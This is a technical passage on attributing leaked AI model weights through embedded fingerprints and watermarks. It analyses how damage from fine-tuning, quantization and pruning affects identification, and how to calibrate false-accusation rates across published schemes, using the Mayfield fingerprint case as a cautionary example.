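The information limit also applies to weights, with surviving codeword bits in place of tokens. Suppose each copy in the running example also carries a 256-bit mark common to all copies, and damage flips 30 percent of the bits in both marks. The common mark still agrees in about 179 positions, more than six standard deviations above the 128 expected from an unrelated model, so the developer can be confident that the file is its own. The 64-bit codeword now carries at most 7.6 bits of information, less than the 10 needed to single out one of 1,000 recipients. Any method will fail to name the source at least 14 percent of the time, and at least 57 percent of the time with a million recipients. With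 1,000 recipients, naming the nearest match would fail considerably more often than 14 percent of the time, because the source would average about 45 agreeing bits, roughly the same as the best-matching innocent recipient.

A developer tracing leaked weights is limited to the codeword in the file, while someone tracing text can sometimes wait for the same user to write more. Sending more prompts to a model behind an API can make the reading of the codeword more accurate, but it can't add positions that the developer never marked.

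Li and colleagues' exact-match decoder is of little use for damaged weights, since a single edit makes it fail. The accusation threshold still works with approximate scores, as long as the developer can calculate how often an innocent recipient would reach it.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

The investigation of the March 2004 Madrid train bombings showed the danger of searching a long list for similar entries. Spanish investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its own files for a match. The search produced 20 similar prints, according to *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints*, a critical 2006 article in CounterPunch. An FBI examiner concluded that the fourth-ranked print, from the left index finger of Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield, was a match. Mayfield's prints were on file because he had been an Army officer.

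OODA Loop (2004) reported that Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before the authorities admitted the mistake. Spanish officials said they had warned the Americans early on that the prints didn't match. The FBI initially blamed the poor quality of the print from Madrid.

The US Justice Department's inspector general investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). According to a 2009 blog post of the same title, the review's executive summary gives the "unusual similarity" between Mayfield's print and that of Daoud, the true source, as the primary cause. But the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006) quotes the inspector general as finding that the examiners overlooked "important differences" between the prints.

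A resemblance that would be remarkable in a suspect chosen for other reasons is much less surprising when a computer has searched a large file for it. The examiners' list was open, meaning that it might not include the source, and in fact none of the 20 candidates was the source. Choosing the top-ranked candidate instead of the fourth would only have implicated a different innocent person. A developer has one advantage over the FBI, which is that it can choose the fingerprints and so can use codewords that are far apart.

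CounterPunch also reports that two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, but both knew a colleague had already declared one. A developer who wants a second opinion on a leaked model should therefore have the mark read by someone who doesn't know which recipient is suspected or what that recipient's codeword is.

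## What fine-tuning, quantization and pruning do to attribution

People who use a leaked model often fine-tune, quantize or prune it, and each of these changes can damage its fingerprint. This lowers the true source's score but leaves innocent recipients' scores roughly the same. The risk of accusing an innocent recipient therefore doesn't change if the developer keeps the threshold fixed. It rises if the developer responds by lowering the threshold or naming whoever scores highest.

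### Why damage lowers only the source's score

In the running example, damage that flips each bit with probability *p* lowers the source's average score from 64 to 64(1 − *p*). An innocent recipient's average stays at 32, because each bit of that recipient's codeword was set by a coin toss and is as likely to match a flipped bit as the original.

The table shows how often each of three rules finds the source among 1,000 recipients.

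| Bits flipped | Source's average score | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 45 | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.6 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 51.2 | 60% | 98% | 96% |
| 30% | 44.8 | 5.6% | 54% | 50% |
| 40% | 38.4 | 0.07% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With a threshold of 51, the chance of accusing an innocent recipient is 0.09 percent, and with a threshold of 45 it is 54 percent, regardless of how damaged the fingerprint is. Nearest match always names someone, so it accuses an innocent recipient whenever it misses the leaker. This happens in 94 percent of leaks when damage flips 40 percent of the bits.

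Tests on altered models can make nearest-match attribution look safer than it is. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares each altered model with six families of base models and picks the most similar. This method chose correctly for all 76 models, with the widest margins for quantized models and the narrowest for models merged with others. But there were only six candidates, and the right one was always among them. *DistDNA* (2026), which also identifies models by their behaviour, warns that a false attribution can cause legal harm, especially if the true model is missing from the candidates.

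The argument that innocent scores don't change depends on the damage being unrelated to anyone's codeword. Even errors that favor one symbol are harmless when the codewords come from fair coin tosses. If a program returns 0 for every bit it can't read, innocent recipients still match about half of those bits. If the code uses some symbols more often than others, a program that defaults to the more common symbol would raise the agreement count of everyone who has it. Tardos's scoring avoids this by giving fewer points for common symbols. The developer still has to measure innocent scores on a real network after pruning and retraining.

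### Erased bits do less harm than flipped ones

A bit is flipped if the developer misreads it without knowing, and erased if the developer can tell that it is unreadable and leaves it out.

Suppose damage affects 14 of the 64 fingerprint bits. If the damage flips them, the source still matches 50 bits, and an innocent recipient has a 3.5 in a million chance of matching at least that many. If the damage erases them, the source matches all 50 remaining bits, and an innocent recipient has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of doing the same. To keep η below one in a thousand with 1,000 recipients, the developer can tolerate 13 flipped bits but 44 erased ones, because matching all 20 remaining bits is enough.

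A developer who guesses the erased bits loses this advantage. About half of the guesses will be wrong, so 28 erased bits turn into about 14 flipped ones.

The threshold also has to change with the number of readable bits. A threshold of 51 out of 64 requires about 80 percent agreement. If only 20 bits are readable and the developer still requires 80 percent, an innocent recipient has a 0.6 percent chance of matching the necessary 16 or more. Among 1,000 recipients, about six innocent ones would reach the threshold on average, and η would be 99.7 percent. The developer must also decide which bits are unreadable before looking at any codeword. Otherwise, the developer could easily discard the bits that disagree with a suspect's codeword.

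Many readings fall between the two cases. A method that reads each bit from the sign of a number can also use the number's size, because a number close to zero is more likely to have changed sign. If 20 percent of the 64 bits are wrong, but all the errors are among 32 bits with small numbers, the other 32 bits are correct and could identify the source among 1,000 recipients by themselves.

When marks that consist of secret prompts and preset replies fail, they are usually erased. The model then usually gives an ordinary answer, which doesn't match any other recipient's preset reply. This protects innocent recipients only if the developer requires a close match. Chen and colleagues report that 94.3 to 100 percent of their per-user marks survived quantization to 8 bits. They count a mark as present if the reply has become significantly more similar to the preset one, at the 5 percent level.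 A developer who used a 5 percent test on each of 1,000 recipients could expect to match about 50 innocent ones. The survival rate measures how often the right mark is found, so it doesn't include these false matches.

Other marks lose bits in blocks. *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) edits a model so that it answers certain mathematical questions with a particular list of five numbers out of 89 correct ones. Each list encodes a 32-bit block, so a 128-bit mark takes four questions. One wrong number can change many bits in its own block but none in the other three, so it is better to score whole blocks than single bits. If recipients' blocks are random, an innocent recipient matches a given block with a probability of about 1 in 4 billion, and one surviving block is enough to identify the source among 1,000 recipients. The developer can also recognize some of the damage, because an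 answer with a number outside the permitted range doesn't encode anything and its block counts as erased.

### How many recipients a damaged mark can tell apart

Information theory limits how many recipients a damaged codeword can distinguish. If damage flips a fraction *p* of *n* bits, the developer can name one of N recipients reliably only if

$$\log_2 N \le n\,(1-H(p)),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

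If each bit of an *n*-bit codeword flips with probability *p*, the entropy H(*p*) measures in bits how uncertain it is whether a given bit has flipped. Damage can turn one codeword into roughly 2^(*n*H(*p*)) different readings. There are only 2^*n* possible readings, so at most about 2^(*n*(1−H(*p*))) codewords can each have their own set of readings without overlap. If bits are erased instead of flipped, the exponent in this limit is the number of bits that remain.

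| Share of 64 bits damaged | Limit if flipped | Recipients this allows | Limit if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 bits | 17 billion | 58 bits |
| 20% | 18 bits | 228,000 | 51 bits |
| 30% | 8 bits | 190 | 45 bits |
| 40% | 2 bits | 3 | 38 bits |

A 64-bit codeword is too short to reliably identify one of a million recipients when 20 percent of its bits are flipped, or one of 1,000 when 30 percent are flipped. For 1,000 recipients, the codeword would need at least 84 bits with 30 percent flipped and 343 bits with 40 percent flipped.

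Real codes approach this ideal limit only as codewords become very long, so the limit is more useful for showing when attribution is hopeless than for showing when it is safe. At 20 percent damage, the limit is 228,000 recipients. But if that many recipients have random 64-bit codewords, choosing the nearest match identifies the wrong recipient in 33 percent of leaks. Even with 1,000 recipients, it is wrong in 4 percent.

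If all copies also carry a common mark, a developer can estimate *p*, the probability that a bit is wrong, before comparing the leaked copy with anybody's codeword. The developer knows the original common mark, so the share of its bits that are now wrong gives the estimate. With 256 common bits, 30 percent of them wrong, the standard error is about three percentage points. If the estimate is too high for the codewords to distinguish the recipients, the developer can stop without testing anyone. The estimate is only useful if damage affects the common mark and the codewords about equally, which is more likely if they are in the same layers.

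Related fields have similar limits. *Fundamental Limits of Biometric Identification Systems with Strong Secrecy* (2020) analyses systems that identify one of exponentially many enrolled users. *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* bounds what a code can achieve against colluders by calculating how much information the pirated copy carries about their codewords.

### How much damage ordinary reuse does

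Quantization rounds every weight to one of 256 values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, or four at 2 bits. If each bit of the mark depends on thousands of weights, many of the rounding errors cancel out, so 8-bit quantization rarely damages the mark much. Pruning removes weights that hold part of the mark, and some kinds remove whole sections of the network. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and usually changes them more when it uses more data.

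*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching a model secret prompts and replies. The table gives the share of replies that survived, averaged over up to four models with 6 to 8 billion weights.

| Method | Intact | 4-bit quantization | 20% pruning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary phrases | 72.8% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 78.0% |
| Searching for prompts, with no change to the weights | 73.6% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 38.0% |
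| Training on garbled text in the form of instructions | 93.8% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Training on tokens the model has rarely seen | 89.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 25.0% |
| Editing a few selected layers (FPEdit) | 100% | 99.5% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

An average across models can hide complete failure on some of them. The method based on rarely seen tokens kept all its replies on LLaMA2-7B after full fine-tuning, but none on the other three models. A developer therefore can't assume that a mark that survives on one model will survive on another. Some of the smaller differences must be noise, since two methods did better after damage than before.

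These tests concern only ownership, for which a 90 percent survival rate is excellent. The value of that rate for attribution depends on whether the other 10 percent are erased or look like another recipient's mark.

EditMark's 128-bit marks survived 8-bit quantization intact on all five models tested, but 4-bit quantization destroyed part of them. After three passes of fine-tuning on 2,000 texts, more than 90 percent of the blocks survived on four models, but noticeably fewer did on Qwen-7B. *EmbTracker* (2026) gives each participant in federated training a different mark and reports that these marks withstand moderate pruning, with slight losses after some fine-tuning. Methods that compare weights directly can be more fragile. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested ways to recognize a model's descendants and found that one measure of similarity between weights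 fell almost to zero after pruning removed parts of Llama-2-7b.

### PPMoE: two readings of the same damaged copy

Liu and colleagues report the most detailed results for a long list of recipients. They tested PPMoE, their method for mixture-of-experts models, on five models with about 7 to 31 billion weights.

The standard codeword has 16 positions and four symbols, so it requires 64 small weight adjustments, and each licensee's copy contains 16 of them. The adjustments change only the attention layers, where the network combines information from different tokens, so the router and the experts stay the same. Liu and colleagues can't reserve the most used experts for the symbols, because ordinary prompts would activate those anyway.

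Sixteen adjustments in one copy can interfere with one another, so part of the training uses random combinations of them. In testing, the full codeword was recovered from all 50 copies with this step, but from only 25 of 50 without it. Training all the adjustments took one to two hours on a single graphics card for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed, and assembling a new licensee's copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds.

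The developer reads a position from the routing by running 24 prompts that contain the position's trigger through the leaked model and the unmarked base model. A symbol counts as present if the leaked model picks its expert more often than the base model does, by at least five standard deviations. If no symbol reaches that level, the developer counts the position as erased. The developer can instead read the weights by subtracting the base model from the leaked one and estimating how much of each adjustment the difference contains. In intact copies, this estimate was above 0.9998 for the licensee's 16 adjustments and about 0.0001 for the others.

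Both readings identified every intact copy, but they gave very different results after pruning. Some users save memory by removing experts that a model seldom uses, and these may include the expert reserved for a position.

| Experts removed from the marked layers | Positions read correctly from routing | Licensee identified from routing | Licensee identified from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69–77% | At least 90.1% | 100% |
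| 50% | 33–59% | 12.3–72.9% | 100% |

The ranges cover the five models, and the identification rates are for 10,000 licensees. Reading the weights still works because the adjustments are in the attention layers, which this kind of pruning doesn't change. A developer who can get the file should read the weights before concluding that the mark is gone. If the model is available only through an API, the developer has to rely on its answers. Liu and colleagues recovered at least 71 percent of positions from answers after the same pruning.

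The identification rate counts only copies traced to the right licensee, so a copy traced to the wrong licensee and a copy traced to nobody both count as failures. With half the experts removed, PPMoE failed to identify between 27 and 88 percent of copies, depending on the model. If the procedure named nobody in all these cases, it accused no innocent licensee. If it named the best match, up to 88 percent of leaks could have led to a false accusation. Liu and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, so their results don't show how often PPMoE would accuse the wrong licensee.

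Quantization did little harm to the fingerprint until it made the model practically useless. At 3 bits or more, two advanced quantization methods left at least 95 percent of positions readable from both the routing and the weights. At 2 bits, readings from the routing mostly failed. Readings from the weights still recovered every position under one method, but at most 34 percent under the other. At that point, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was almost nine times as high or worse. The files in the Mistral leak had roughly two, four and five bits per weight, so damage in this range is realistic, although those files used different quantization methods.

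After fine-tuning, at least 98 percent of positions could still be read from the routing. This was a light test, with 300 training steps and two examples per step. By comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on 15,000 to 52,000 examples, with three passes over the data.

### Near neighbours among 10,000 licensees

PPMoE's codewords are much closer together than 16 positions with four symbols might suggest. For each position, Liu and colleagues first draw a probability for each symbol from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2, which extends Tardos's distribution to more than two symbols. They then draw each licensee's symbol according to those probabilities. Some symbols are therefore much commoner than others. With *q* symbols and parameter κ (kappa), two licensees have the same symbol at a position with probability

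$$\frac{\kappa+1}{q\kappa+1}=\frac{1/2+1}{4\times 1/2+1}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Two licensees agree at any given position with probability one half. The probability would be one quarter if all four symbols were equally likely. The number of positions at which they agree therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in 16 fair coin tosses. The table shows how many near neighbours a licensee can expect among the 9,999 others, excluding identical codewords.

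| Positions that differ | Neighbours in PPMoE's code | Neighbours with equally likely symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 0.003 |
| 1 to 3 | 106 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 4 | 384 | 0.4 |

These are averages over all the codebooks the method could produce. A particular codebook may be considerably more or less crowded, and licensees with common symbols have the most neighbours.

Crowding does no harm while all 16 positions are readable. Pruning half the experts left about five to nine correct positions in the routing. If the developer can tell which positions survived, an average of about 20 innocent licensees match the source at all of them when nine survive, and more than 300 do when five survive. The developer can still identify some sources because their surviving symbols are rare, but has to abstain or guess for the others.

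Liu and colleagues accept this crowding because biased codewords help to trace colluders. When several licensees average their copies, the developer can read from the weights what fraction of the group had each symbol, then look for a group of licensees that would produce those fractions. The table shows the largest group in which Liu and colleagues found every colluder in all trials, using intact copies.

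| Licensees | 16 positions | 8 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5 | None |

As the list of licensees grows, the developer can trace only smaller groups of colluders, because more groups produce the same fractions. With 8 positions, two colluders can leave at most 100 million different patterns, and 10,000 licensees form 50 million pairs. Every pair could therefore have its own pattern if the codewords were perfectly spread out. With random and biased codewords, many pairs share a pattern, and the developer can't tell which pair is guilty. Liu and colleagues recommend longer codewords or more symbols as the number of licensees grows.

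### Loosening a threshold after heavy fine-tuning

A developer may be tempted to relax the test when fine-tuning has weakened a mark. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a way that makes the added risk of false accusation easy to calculate.

Guo and colleagues put their mark in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token. Each user has a secret key that covers 50 rows. They compute a matrix from the model's embedding and attention weights that resists common ways of rewriting a network without changing its output. They then adjust the 50 rows so that scrambling them according to the user's key and multiplying the matrix by the result gives values close to zero.

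To test a user, the developer repeats the calculation with that user's key and with many random keys. In an intact copy, the true key's result is closer to zero than almost all the others. A row counts as a match if the user's key ranks within a chosen top share β (beta) of the random ones, and the developer accuses the user if at least ρ (rho) of the 50 rows match. An innocent user's key is no better than a random one, so each row matches with probability β, and

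$$\varepsilon=\sum_{k=\rho}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\beta^k(1-\beta)^{50-k}.$$

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models for five passes over up to 100,000 examples. In one test of multi-user marks on Gemma-2B, after the heaviest fine-tuning, the true key ranked in the top 1 percent for only 11 of the 50 rows, in the top 10 percent for 33, and in the top 20 percent for 38. If the developer requires 30 matching rows, they would miss this source with a cutoff (β) of 1 percent but find it with 10 or 20 percent.

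| Top share (β) | Rows required (ρ) | ε | η, 1,000 users | η, 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 10% | 30 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20% | 30 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00007% | 0.007% |
| 20% | 28 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1% | 65% |

Loosening the threshold from 1 to 20 percent multiplies ε by more than 10³⁷, but η stays tiny because the original test was far stricter than necessary. Loosening it further to 30 percent, the highest value Guo and colleagues considered, would make a false accusation more likely than not with 100,000 users, so a developer can't judge the risk of a looser threshold by the size of the change.

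A shorter mark can tolerate only a much smaller increase in β. Suppose it has 16 rows and the developer requires ten of them, about the same proportion as for the longer mark. With 1,000 users, raising β from 1 to 20 percent would increase η from less than one in a trillion to 22 percent.

A looser cut-off can give stronger evidence against the true source. In the Gemma-2B example, the probability that an innocent user would get 11 rows into the top 1 percent is about 3 × 10⁻¹². For 33 rows in the top 10 percent it is 2 × 10⁻²¹, and for 38 rows in the top 20 percent it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Heavy fine-tuning had pushed many of the rows just out of the top 1 percent, and the 10 percent cut-off recovers them without letting in many chance matches. If the developer tries all three cut-offs and keeps the strongest result, each probability should be multiplied by three, which makes little difference when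 the probabilities are this small.

Requiring fewer rows also catches more sources. Guo and colleagues estimate that for weaker models such as Gemma-2B, each row has about a 70 percent chance of staying in the top 20 percent. At that rate, requiring 28 rows instead of 30 cuts the miss rate from 4.8 to 1.2 percent but multiplies ε by about 31.

Both calculations treat the 50 rows as independent, but this assumption is less reliable for the miss rates than for the false-match rates. It is reasonable for an innocent user because the key scrambles each row separately and at random. When the user is the true source, fine-tuning can disturb the matrix that all 50 rows depend on, so many rows may fail together. The developer would then miss more sources than the formula predicts, and loosening the test further to catch them would increase the risk of accusing innocent users.

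## Checking whether a claimed false-match rate is true

Very small values of ε, the per-comparison false-match rate, are usually calculated rather than measured. Guo and colleagues' formula gives 7 in 10 billion at one setting, but nobody has run the billions of tests needed to confirm it. Such a figure is right only if the formula's assumptions about innocent recipients' scores hold, so the developer needs evidence about the actual scores.

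### Where the chance distribution comes from

The easiest way to get a false-match rate is to assume that each bit of an innocent recipient's codeword has a one-half chance of matching the bit read from the leaked model. If the developer chose the codeword bits by fair coin tosses, this assumption fails only when the bits read from the model depend on the innocent recipient's codeword. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) warn in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* that this can happen in federated learning. Each data owner trains a marked copy and sends back changes that may carry traces of the mark. The server mixes these changes into everyone's copy, so a leaked copy may contain traces of innocent data owners' marks.

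In some schemes, a recipient's secret key determines which weights the developer reads and how to combine them. The developer can test this reading procedure with random keys that belong to nobody. If those keys often produce a match, the procedure finds marks that aren't there. But this test can't reveal traces of other recipients' marks, because nobody embedded anything with the random keys.

A developer can also score codewords that it never issued, as it can when setting a threshold for one leak. Meerwald and Furon point out that these are certain to be innocent, since nobody could have used them to make the copy. They estimate that a Tardos code with 300 positions has about 2¹⁶⁷ typical codewords, far more than are needed for at most 100 million users. With a million users and a tolerable per-leak false-match rate (η) of one in 10,000, the threshold has to correspond to a per-user rate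 (ε) of one in 10 billion. Meerwald and Furon use rare-event analysis to estimate a range for that threshold, then choose the top of the range to protect innocent users. Their experiments confirmed the method at an η of one in a thousand.

Unissued codewords are good controls if the developer embeds each recipient's mark separately. They are worse controls if the developer adjusts the marks to work well together, because only the issued codewords go through that adjustment. The developer can avoid this by adding fictitious recipients to the list before adjusting the marks, making their copies the same way as everyone else's, and never sending those copies out.

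Running the whole procedure on unrelated models, which other people trained without any mark, measures how often it leads to an accusation when no recipient is the source. This test also shows whether ordinary models tend to give answers that happen to fit some recipient's codeword. It can't show how an innocent recipient scores when another recipient's marked copy leaks.

### The rule of three

If a developer makes *n* independent comparisons with innocent codewords and finds no false match, ε may still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the value at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

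$$(1-\varepsilon)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a thousand comparisons without a false match show only that the false-match rate ε is probably below 0.3 percent. To support a claimed rate of one in a million, the developer needs about three million comparisons without a false match, or 4.7 million if one of them produces a false match.

People who test fingerprint and face scanners have the same problem. The BSI (2006) edition of the international standard for biometric testing gives the rule of three for independent comparisons with identical error rates. It also gives a "rule of 30", by which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the measured one. If the false-match rate is one in a million, getting 30 errors takes about 30 million comparisons.

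A developer could instead test η directly. To support an η of one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 independent leaks with no false accusations. No developer has that many real leaks, so a developer would have to make test leaks by damaging its own marked copies.

### Three leaked copies and a million codewords

Suppose a developer makes three test leaks, scores each against a million unissued codewords and finds no false match. Those three million comparisons support an ε of one in a million for the three readings tested. That rate may not hold for the next leak, because in many schemes ε depends on how the damage has changed the reading.

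For example, suppose that one leaked copy in 20 has been retrained in a way that raises ε to one in a thousand. The average ε over all leaks is then at least 50 in a million. But three test leaks chosen at random would include no such copy 86 percent of the time, and the developer would see nothing wrong. After testing three leaks and finding no such copy, the developer couldn't even rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that 60 percent of leaks had been retrained this way.

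A developer that compares 100 test leaks with the same 20 recipients has still tested only 20 codewords. It must test many codewords to support a claim about the false-match rate for future recipients, just as it must test many separately damaged copies to support a claim about future leaks.

### What BlackCATT's tests show

*BlackCATT* needs such tests because its training may break an assumption behind its formula. The server starts with 250 trigger images of random noise and adjusts them during training so that each data-owner's copy learns its assigned answers more easily. The formula assumes that the triggers are unrelated to the assigned answers, but adjusted triggers may acquire features that make even an unmarked model more likely to give particular answers.

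The researchers set ε to one in a million and saw no false accusations in any of their experiments on image classifiers. They tested each setting on 100 simulated leaks, or 50 when the colluders also fine-tuned the model. By the rule of three, 100 leaks with no false accusations show only that η is below about 3 percent. With 20 data-owners, two of them colluding, 100 leaks involve 1,800 comparisons with innocent data-owners. Even if these comparisons were independent, they would show only that ε is below about one in 600.

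The researchers therefore raised the nominal ε to one in ten, which should produce enough false accusations to count. They simulated 100 leaks for each experiment with 20 data-owners and 500 for those with 40 or 60. The table shows how often the procedure named an innocent data-owner.

| Data-owners | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
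| 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The procedure was also tested on 250 unmarked models with the same architecture, trained from scratch, against a list of 60 data-owners. It accused somebody for 21 of the models (8.4 percent).

*BlackCATT* describes the 8.4 percent as close to the theoretical limit of 10 percent, but the formula limits the risk to one given data-owner, whereas 8.4 percent is the chance of accusing at least one of the 60. If each of the 60 had an independent 10 percent risk, the procedure would accuse somebody for 99.8 percent of unrelated models. A combined 8.4 percent chance implies an average risk of about 0.15 percent for each data-owner, so the risk in this test was far below the formula's limit.

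The rates for real leaks are low partly because, in the version Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González describe, the questioning stops as soon as anyone's score crosses the threshold. If several data-owners cross at once, *BlackCATT* counts only the highest scorer. A lone leaker tends to cross early, which leaves innocent data-owners little time to collect points. Five colluders each score less, so the questioning lasts longer, which probably explains why false accusations appeared only in that case. A developer who kept questioning to catch the other colluders would expose innocent data-owners to more risk than the table suggests.

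Testing at a setting with a claimed false-match rate of one in ten also can't confirm a claim of one in a million at a stricter setting. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 has a quirk that always leads to a false accusation. A sample of 250 models would probably include none of these. But at the stricter setting, they alone would cause 1,000 false accusations per million unrelated models. A risk of one in a million for each of 60 data-owners implies only about 60.

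### False matches that keep hitting the same recipient

*BlackCATT* reports a more worrying result in a footnote. The main experiments drew the assigned answers much as PPMoE draws its symbols, with κ (kappa) at 0.5, so some answers were far more common than others. Earlier work had found that a κ of 100, which makes all answers almost equally likely, was better at catching colluders in neural networks. With κ at 100, however, the procedure falsely accused specific users at a rate the researchers call "non-negligible". This happened particularly with the VGG16 network, after colluders had merged their copies, pruned the result heavily and retrained it.

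According to the researchers, retraining removed most of the mark and restored the model's ordinary tendencies. The model then answered the triggers much as an unmarked model would, and some innocent users' assigned answers happened to fit those tendencies. Any leak retrained in the same way will tend to point to the same users, so the error is systematic and does not average out over many leaks.

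Correcting for N, the number of recipients, doesn't fix a systematic error. Suppose each trigger has ten equally likely answers. Under the Tardos score, which *BlackCATT* uses, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent user should match 10 percent of the time and score zero on average. But if an innocent user's assigned answers agree with the model's usual answers on 40 percent of triggers, that user gains an average of one point per trigger.

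| Triggers | Score of the unlucky user | Threshold at ε of 1 in a million | Threshold corrected for 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 141 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 219 | 284 |

The correction raises the threshold to account for chance matches, but this user's score is high because of bias. Using more triggers makes a false accusation more likely, because the score grows in proportion to the number of triggers while the threshold grows more slowly. A large enough correction would eventually clear the user, but the size of the bias can't be inferred from N, and the higher threshold would also miss more true sources.

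Unissued codewords could miss this error too, because the server never adjusted the triggers to suit them. A better check is to score every real recipient against unmarked models and against other recipients' copies after heavy pruning and retraining. If one recipient keeps scoring high, the developer should replace that recipient's codeword before sending out any copies. The same scores would help a recipient challenge a later accusation. *DistDNA* recommends a process for contesting attributions and calibrated uncertainty, which means stating error rates that match those observed in tests.

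### One query or the whole sequence?

*BlackCATT* compares the scores with a threshold after every query, so an innocent data-owner has up to 250 chances to cross it. The threshold after *t* queries is

$$Z_t=\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{3\sqrt{\tau}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{9\tau}+\frac{2t}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}\right),$$

where τ (tau) is the smallest probability that the code can give to any answer. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González derive this formula from an inequality in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, a paper that uses Bernstein's inequality, a limit of the same kind as Hoeffding's. The result limits an innocent data-owner's chance of being above the threshold after a number of queries fixed in advance. It therefore bounds the error at each query, not over the whole sequence.

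Adding up the limits for 250 queries gives a valid but poor bound for the sequence. At a nominal ε of one in a million, the sum is 250 in a million for each data-owner. At an ε of one in ten, the sum is 25, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The true risk is much smaller than the sum, because a score usually changes little from one query to the next. In the experiments with 100 possible answers, τ was 0.001. At an ε of one in a million, the threshold rises only from 291 to 313 over 250 queries, so an innocent data-owner's score must exceed 291 to ever cross it. Doob's maximal inequality extends the argument behind Bernstein's inequality to the highest score reached along the way. It limits the chance of ever exceeding 291 in 250 queries to 2.8 in a million, so frequent checking weakens the guarantee by a factor of less than three.

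With ten possible answers, τ is 0.01 and the threshold rises from 92 to 141. Applying the same argument to five blocks of 50 queries gives a limit of about 20 in a million. All these limits assume that the triggers are unrelated to the answers assigned to innocent data owners.

A developer can get the full guarantee by using the final threshold from the first query onwards. In the 100-answer case, the threshold is then 313 throughout, and the chance that a given innocent data-owner ever crosses it is at most one in a million. The disadvantage to the developer is small, because the threshold starts only 22 points higher, and one match on the rarest answer can add 31.6 points. The developer still needs to correct for N, because the limit covers only one data-owner.

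Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes*, give a similar guarantee for live broadcasts, where the distributor checks every user's score after each position and disconnects anyone above a fixed threshold. They argue that after an innocent user's score crosses the threshold, it is as likely to rise as to fall, so it has at least an even chance of finishing above the threshold. The chance of ever crossing is therefore at most twice the chance of finishing above it. In their example, with a million users, 25 colluders and an η of one in a thousand, checking after every position raises the threshold from 2,345 to 2,448. The codeword grows from 109,585 to 116,561 positions, partly because the new scheme has to catch all the colluders, not just one.

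Their factor of two doesn't directly apply to *BlackCATT*. An innocent data-owner's score falls a little on most queries and occasionally rises a lot, so it isn't equally likely to rise or fall. The threshold also moves, so a score that crosses it early could later be below it without having fallen.

### LineageMark and 200 wrong keys

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tests its marks with wrong keys. The method is for models that several contributors adapt in turn, each adding a mark. Someone who claims to have contributed presents a secret key and a 32-bit codeword. The key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign, and the sign of each group's total gives one bit. To allow for damage, the developer reads each bit from several parts of the network and combines the results. The claim passes if at least 24 of the 32 bits match the codeword.

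Zhang and colleagues tried 50 invalid keys against each of the four marks in one model. Of the 200 invalid claims, 176 passed under an earlier scheme, ELLMark, and one passed under LineageMark.

The ELLMark result shows how badly the coin-toss assumption can fail. If wrong keys produced random bits, only 0.35 percent of the claims would pass. In a separate comparison on the same model, a wrong key under ELLMark recovered an average of 77 percent of the bits across the four marks, which is above the 75 percent threshold, while the right keys recovered 80 percent. LineageMark's single false match is close to the average of 0.7 that coin tosses would produce.

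A false-match rate of 1 in 200 may be acceptable for checking one person's claim, but it is far too high for searching a list of recipients. The table shows what this rate would mean for a leak checked against 1,000 recipients if the comparisons are independent. The interval is the 95 percent confidence interval reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Basis for ε | ε | Expected innocent matches | η |
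|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.09% | 0.9 | 59% |
| Fair coin tosses | 0.35% | 3.5 | 97% |
| Observed, 1 in 200 | 0.50% | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.78% | 28 | Practically 100% |

Even the most favourable figure makes a false accusation more likely than not. The interval may be too narrow, because it treats 50 keys tried four times as 200 independent trials. One match among 50 independent trials would give an interval of roughly 0.35 to 10.5 percent. The test also used only one model, so neither interval allows for differences between models.

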